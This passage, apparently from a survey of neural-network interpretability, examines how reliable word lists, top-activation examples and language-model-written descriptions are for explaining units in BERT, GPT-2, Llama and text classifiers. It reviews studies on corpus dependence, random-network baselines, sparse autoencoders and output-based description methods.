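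Researchers usually record only the n-grams that activate a unit strongly, such as the five-word contexts that Sajjad and colleagues describe in their survey. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes a method called Neuron-to-Graph that looks for n-gram patterns in a feature's activations, then measures on new text how often the patterns are right and how many activations they cover. Testing on new text is essential because a long enough n-gram always fits the text it came from. Recording n-grams works best for convolutional filters, which have a fixed width, although it still leaves out negative n-grams. In an LSTM or transformer, a "not" from twenty words earlier can affect a unit's activation, but a short n-gram won't include it.

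### The same unit on different texts

A unit can also seem to have different meanings in different corpora. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, give the example of unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from novels were about people taking things like a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen the top sentences from only one corpus would probably have found the pattern convincing.

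To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from Quora, novels and two different selections of Wikipedia text. The researchers recorded the 768 activations at the classification token, and annotators then looked for shared properties in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a unit most. Others contained the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, which is a random weighted combination of all 768 units, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing how the sentences had been chosen:

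| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest score on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed from one corpus to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four corpora. This average seems to be based on limited data, because 25 units in four corpora would give 100 sets, and the results cover only 25.

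Their test of single words is broader and more relevant to word lists. They took the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus. For every unit, they divided a corpus's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency steadily rose or fell from group to group. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of unit-token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora. The trend went in the same direction in all four for only 1.6%.

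Roughly 94% of the associations found in one corpus did not hold in all four. The 1.6% that did hold is still far more than chance would produce, and amounts to about 15 tokens per unit, enough to fill a word list. But the tokens with the most consistent trends were mainly quotation marks and words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was", so such a list might reveal more about grammar and style than about topics.

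Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the corpora. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which corpus a sentence came from, so each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences that activate a unit most therefore come from a different region in each corpus. Nearby sentences also tend to resemble each other, so they often share a theme even if the unit does not detect it. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

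These results come from a general-purpose BERT, not a fine-tuned text classifier. A classifier for restaurant reviews mainly processes restaurant reviews, so a word list based on them may describe its units well for that purpose. The list becomes misleading when people use the classifier on other texts or take the list as a unit's general meaning.

The best response is to build the word lists from several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this in a limited way. It takes each unit's top examples from the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, and every set of examples includes at least two of them. This is a weak safeguard, because two collections can be similar, and the one with the strongest activations can still dominate the list. Separate lists for each corpus would be more informative. Words that appear on every list are good candidates for what the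 unit responds to in general, while words that appear on only one may reflect that corpus. Mondal and colleagues found an overlap of 0.95 between two halves of their Amazon reviews, but this can't replace a comparison across corpora because both halves contain the same kind of text.

### The top of a unit's range

Many descriptions of units are based only on the inputs that activate them most. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on each of 100 reviews that ask for a refund and 2 on each of 2,000 reviews with other complaints. The top 20 reviews all ask for refunds. But because the output layer uses every activation, the reviews with other complaints contribute eight times as much to the class score over the whole corpus (a total activation of 4,000 against 500).

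The descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested had this weakness. GPT-4 had written them for about 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL after seeing texts that activated each unit. It then predicted the unit's activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Each score used only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

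Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They had another language model write sentences that fitted each description, and searched a corpus for other text that activated the unit. Units often failed to activate on text that fitted their descriptions, and often activated on text that did not. A unit described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. A unit for colours did not activate on "magenta". The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired descriptions with random units. Among these 300 descriptions, the original score did not help identify the accurate ones, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

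They explain with an example how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The ten texts reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random ones contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts contain it, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

With "2001" in one text out of 1,000, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

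A full unit-word table does better in this respect than a list of top examples. It has a column for "2001", where the firing rate would be zero. It also includes moderate activations if the firing threshold is low enough, although a lower threshold lets in more noise. Written descriptions call for examples from the whole range of activations. *SAEBench* tests each description on two texts with top activations, two others sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and ten random ones. This is an improvement, but four deliberately chosen active texts are still very few.

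Huang and colleagues also tested whether the units have the causal role their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a unit represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such replacements with numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, and found no task in which changing a single unit had the expected effect.

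They then changed groups of units chosen by the descriptions, by how much more strongly the units activated on the concept's words than on other words, or at random. Groups chosen by description did about as well as random groups, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen by activation did far better on every task, though even these contained hundreds of units. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the best match accounted for 80% of the effect. This is good evidence for the kind of statistics in a unit-word table, since measuring which words activate a unit was a better guide to its causal role than GPT-4's descriptions.

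### Information spread over many units

When hundreds of units jointly represent a concept, a word list for one of them shows only part of it. In another test, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a text fitted a description. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.60 using the unit whose description matched best, compared with 0.29 using a random unit. With 16 units, the scores were 0.73 for the best matches and 0.69 for random units. So 16 random units carried nearly as much information about the concept as the 16 best matches.

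A network may not use all the information its units carry. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested separately whether units encode information and whether the model uses it. For example, a group of units encodes grammatical gender if a separate classifier, called a probe, can predict a word's gender from their activations. The model uses that information if changing those activations changes the gender of the word it predicts.

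They studied a multilingual version of BERT on 13 grammatical attributes and nine languages. With three layers, this came to 156 combinations, since not every language has every attribute. For each combination they ranked the 768 units in three ways. Two of the rankings came from trained probes, and the third simply compared mean activations. If $q_j(z)$ is unit $j$'s mean activation on words with the value $z$ (such as feminine), the third ranking for an attribute with two values uses

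$$r_j = |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|.$$

Probe accuracy was an unreliable way to judge the rankings. In some cases, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen units, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than another type did with the top units in its own ranking.

To find out which units the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov first set activations to zero. They could usually do this to about 400 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When they removed more, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation instead of the same word with a different gender or tense. They then tried shifting each selected unit towards its mean for the other value:

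$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is larger for units higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units gave a wrong word in 49% of cases, and in 37% the word was wrong only in its gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero gave a wrong word in 1% of cases, and none of these errors was a simple change of gender.

The ranking by means was usually worse than the others for predicting the attribute with a probe, but in most cases it was the best at finding units that changed the output when shifted. The units that best predict gender are therefore not exactly the ones the model relies on. However, $\alpha_j$ went up to 8, which moves the top unit by eight times the difference between the two means. The experiment shows that the output can respond to these units, but they may matter less at their normal activations.

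If 50 units jointly represent gender, each might activate only slightly more for feminine words, and a reader of their word lists would probably overlook this. Even if switching off one unit does no harm, its information can still affect the output when many units shift together.

Bolukbasi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about describing single units. In their experiment, annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for units, which suggests that BERT's units are no more natural to describe than arbitrary mixtures of them.

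Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find better units to describe, but their features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features.

### Tidy lists from untrained networks

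A clear word list may not show that a network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, some of which kept their trained word embeddings. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent embedding.

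For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores for trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models.

The random-network control helps explain why. Even in a random network, "refund" enters as the same vector each time and the layers transform it consistently, so a feature can pick it out. The random networks produced features for words such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", which are very easy to describe. A trained network also had a feature for economic development.

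To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activation is spread over tokens. If $p_w$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $w$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w.$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if all the activation falls on "refund" and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it tended to be lower and did not show the same increase. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

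Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are inadequate, not that trained networks lack meaningful features. They mention an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. This result may not hold for text, where a rare concept often has its own rare word, which even a random network can pass on. Measures that use labelled concepts could also show a difference, but Chanin found two such measures in *SAEBench* too unreliable to use (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

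Another control leaves the language model intact and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) either set the features' directions or the patterns that activate them to random values and froze them, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. Descriptions of the features in these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On identifying labelled concepts from a few features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In the version whose descriptions matched full training, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so training could still adjust them somewhat. Even so, the small differences make a good score weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

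Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

A partial solution is to retrain the autoencoder from different starting weights and check whether the same features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high description scores from a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear after retraining.

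A similar control for a text classifier would be easy to run. It only requires randomising all the weights except the embeddings and rebuilding the unit-word table. Pre-trained embeddings place words with similar uses close together, so even a random filter that responds to "awful" will probably respond to "terrible". A list of such words therefore does not prove that the filter has learned anything. A list that includes "awful" but not "wonderful" would be better evidence, because embeddings often place opposites close together too.

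### Alternatives to word lists

A description written by a language model can state conditions that a word list can't, such as a unit responding to "be" only when it is the main verb. But it isn't necessarily more accurate. Huang and colleagues found many errors even in the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored well, and in the medical search system discussed earlier, written descriptions predicted activations no better than word lists. Written descriptions can also be vague, whereas a table of firing rates gives a definite prediction for each word. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the unit responds to question marks.

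Some newer methods give each unit several descriptions. For a polysemantic unit, this separates the words into distinct patterns, which a single list does not do, much like grouping a filter's n-grams by their position scores. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that its descriptions are more accurate than those of existing methods and better at capturing distinct concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe polysemantic units in Llama 3.1. For one unit, an earlier method had listed "is", "be" and "it" in many kinds of sentence, while *NeuronScope* narrowed this down to "be" as the main verb of a statement. A narrower description is not necessarily better, however. Adding descriptions also always covers more of a unit's activations, so a fair test has to count the texts that fit a description but leave the unit inactive.

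Other methods describe a unit by its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this in language models. One multiplies the vector that represents a feature by the model's output weights, which scores how much the feature promotes or suppresses each token. The other sets the feature to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns the resulting tokens into a description. In one example, a feature activated on sentences about business competition but promoted words about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a list of activating words would probably miss.

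Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these methods with descriptions based on top activations, using about 12,000 features and units from four models. To test the input side, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature, according to its description, and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation, which is a lenient standard. To test the output side, the researchers amplified the feature while its model generated text. A second language model then used the description to try to pick this text out from two others.

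Descriptions based on activations did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by up to 15% to 30%. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests, and for Gemma-2 the combinations were 6% to 10% better than the best single method. The output-based descriptions also helped the researchers find inputs that activate features previously thought to be dead.

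In the last layer of a text classifier, the class weights show exactly how each unit affects the output, so listing a unit's words with its class weights is a simple way to describe both its input and its output. The new methods for combining these descriptions would be more useful for units in earlier layers, where no single weight shows a unit's effect on the classes.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to small groups of units in Llama 3.1. For each group, a language model receives up to 100 text excerpts, along with Llama's three most likely next tokens before and after the group is removed. It then describes the group's function, the effect of removing it, and a typical text in enough detail to write similar ones. Unlike a word list, this description treats several units as a single group and includes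 their effect. Its accuracy still has to be tested on new texts, which is easier because it describes a typical text in detail. A researcher could do the same with a text classifier by switching off a group of units and listing the words that are unusually common in the documents whose predicted class changes.
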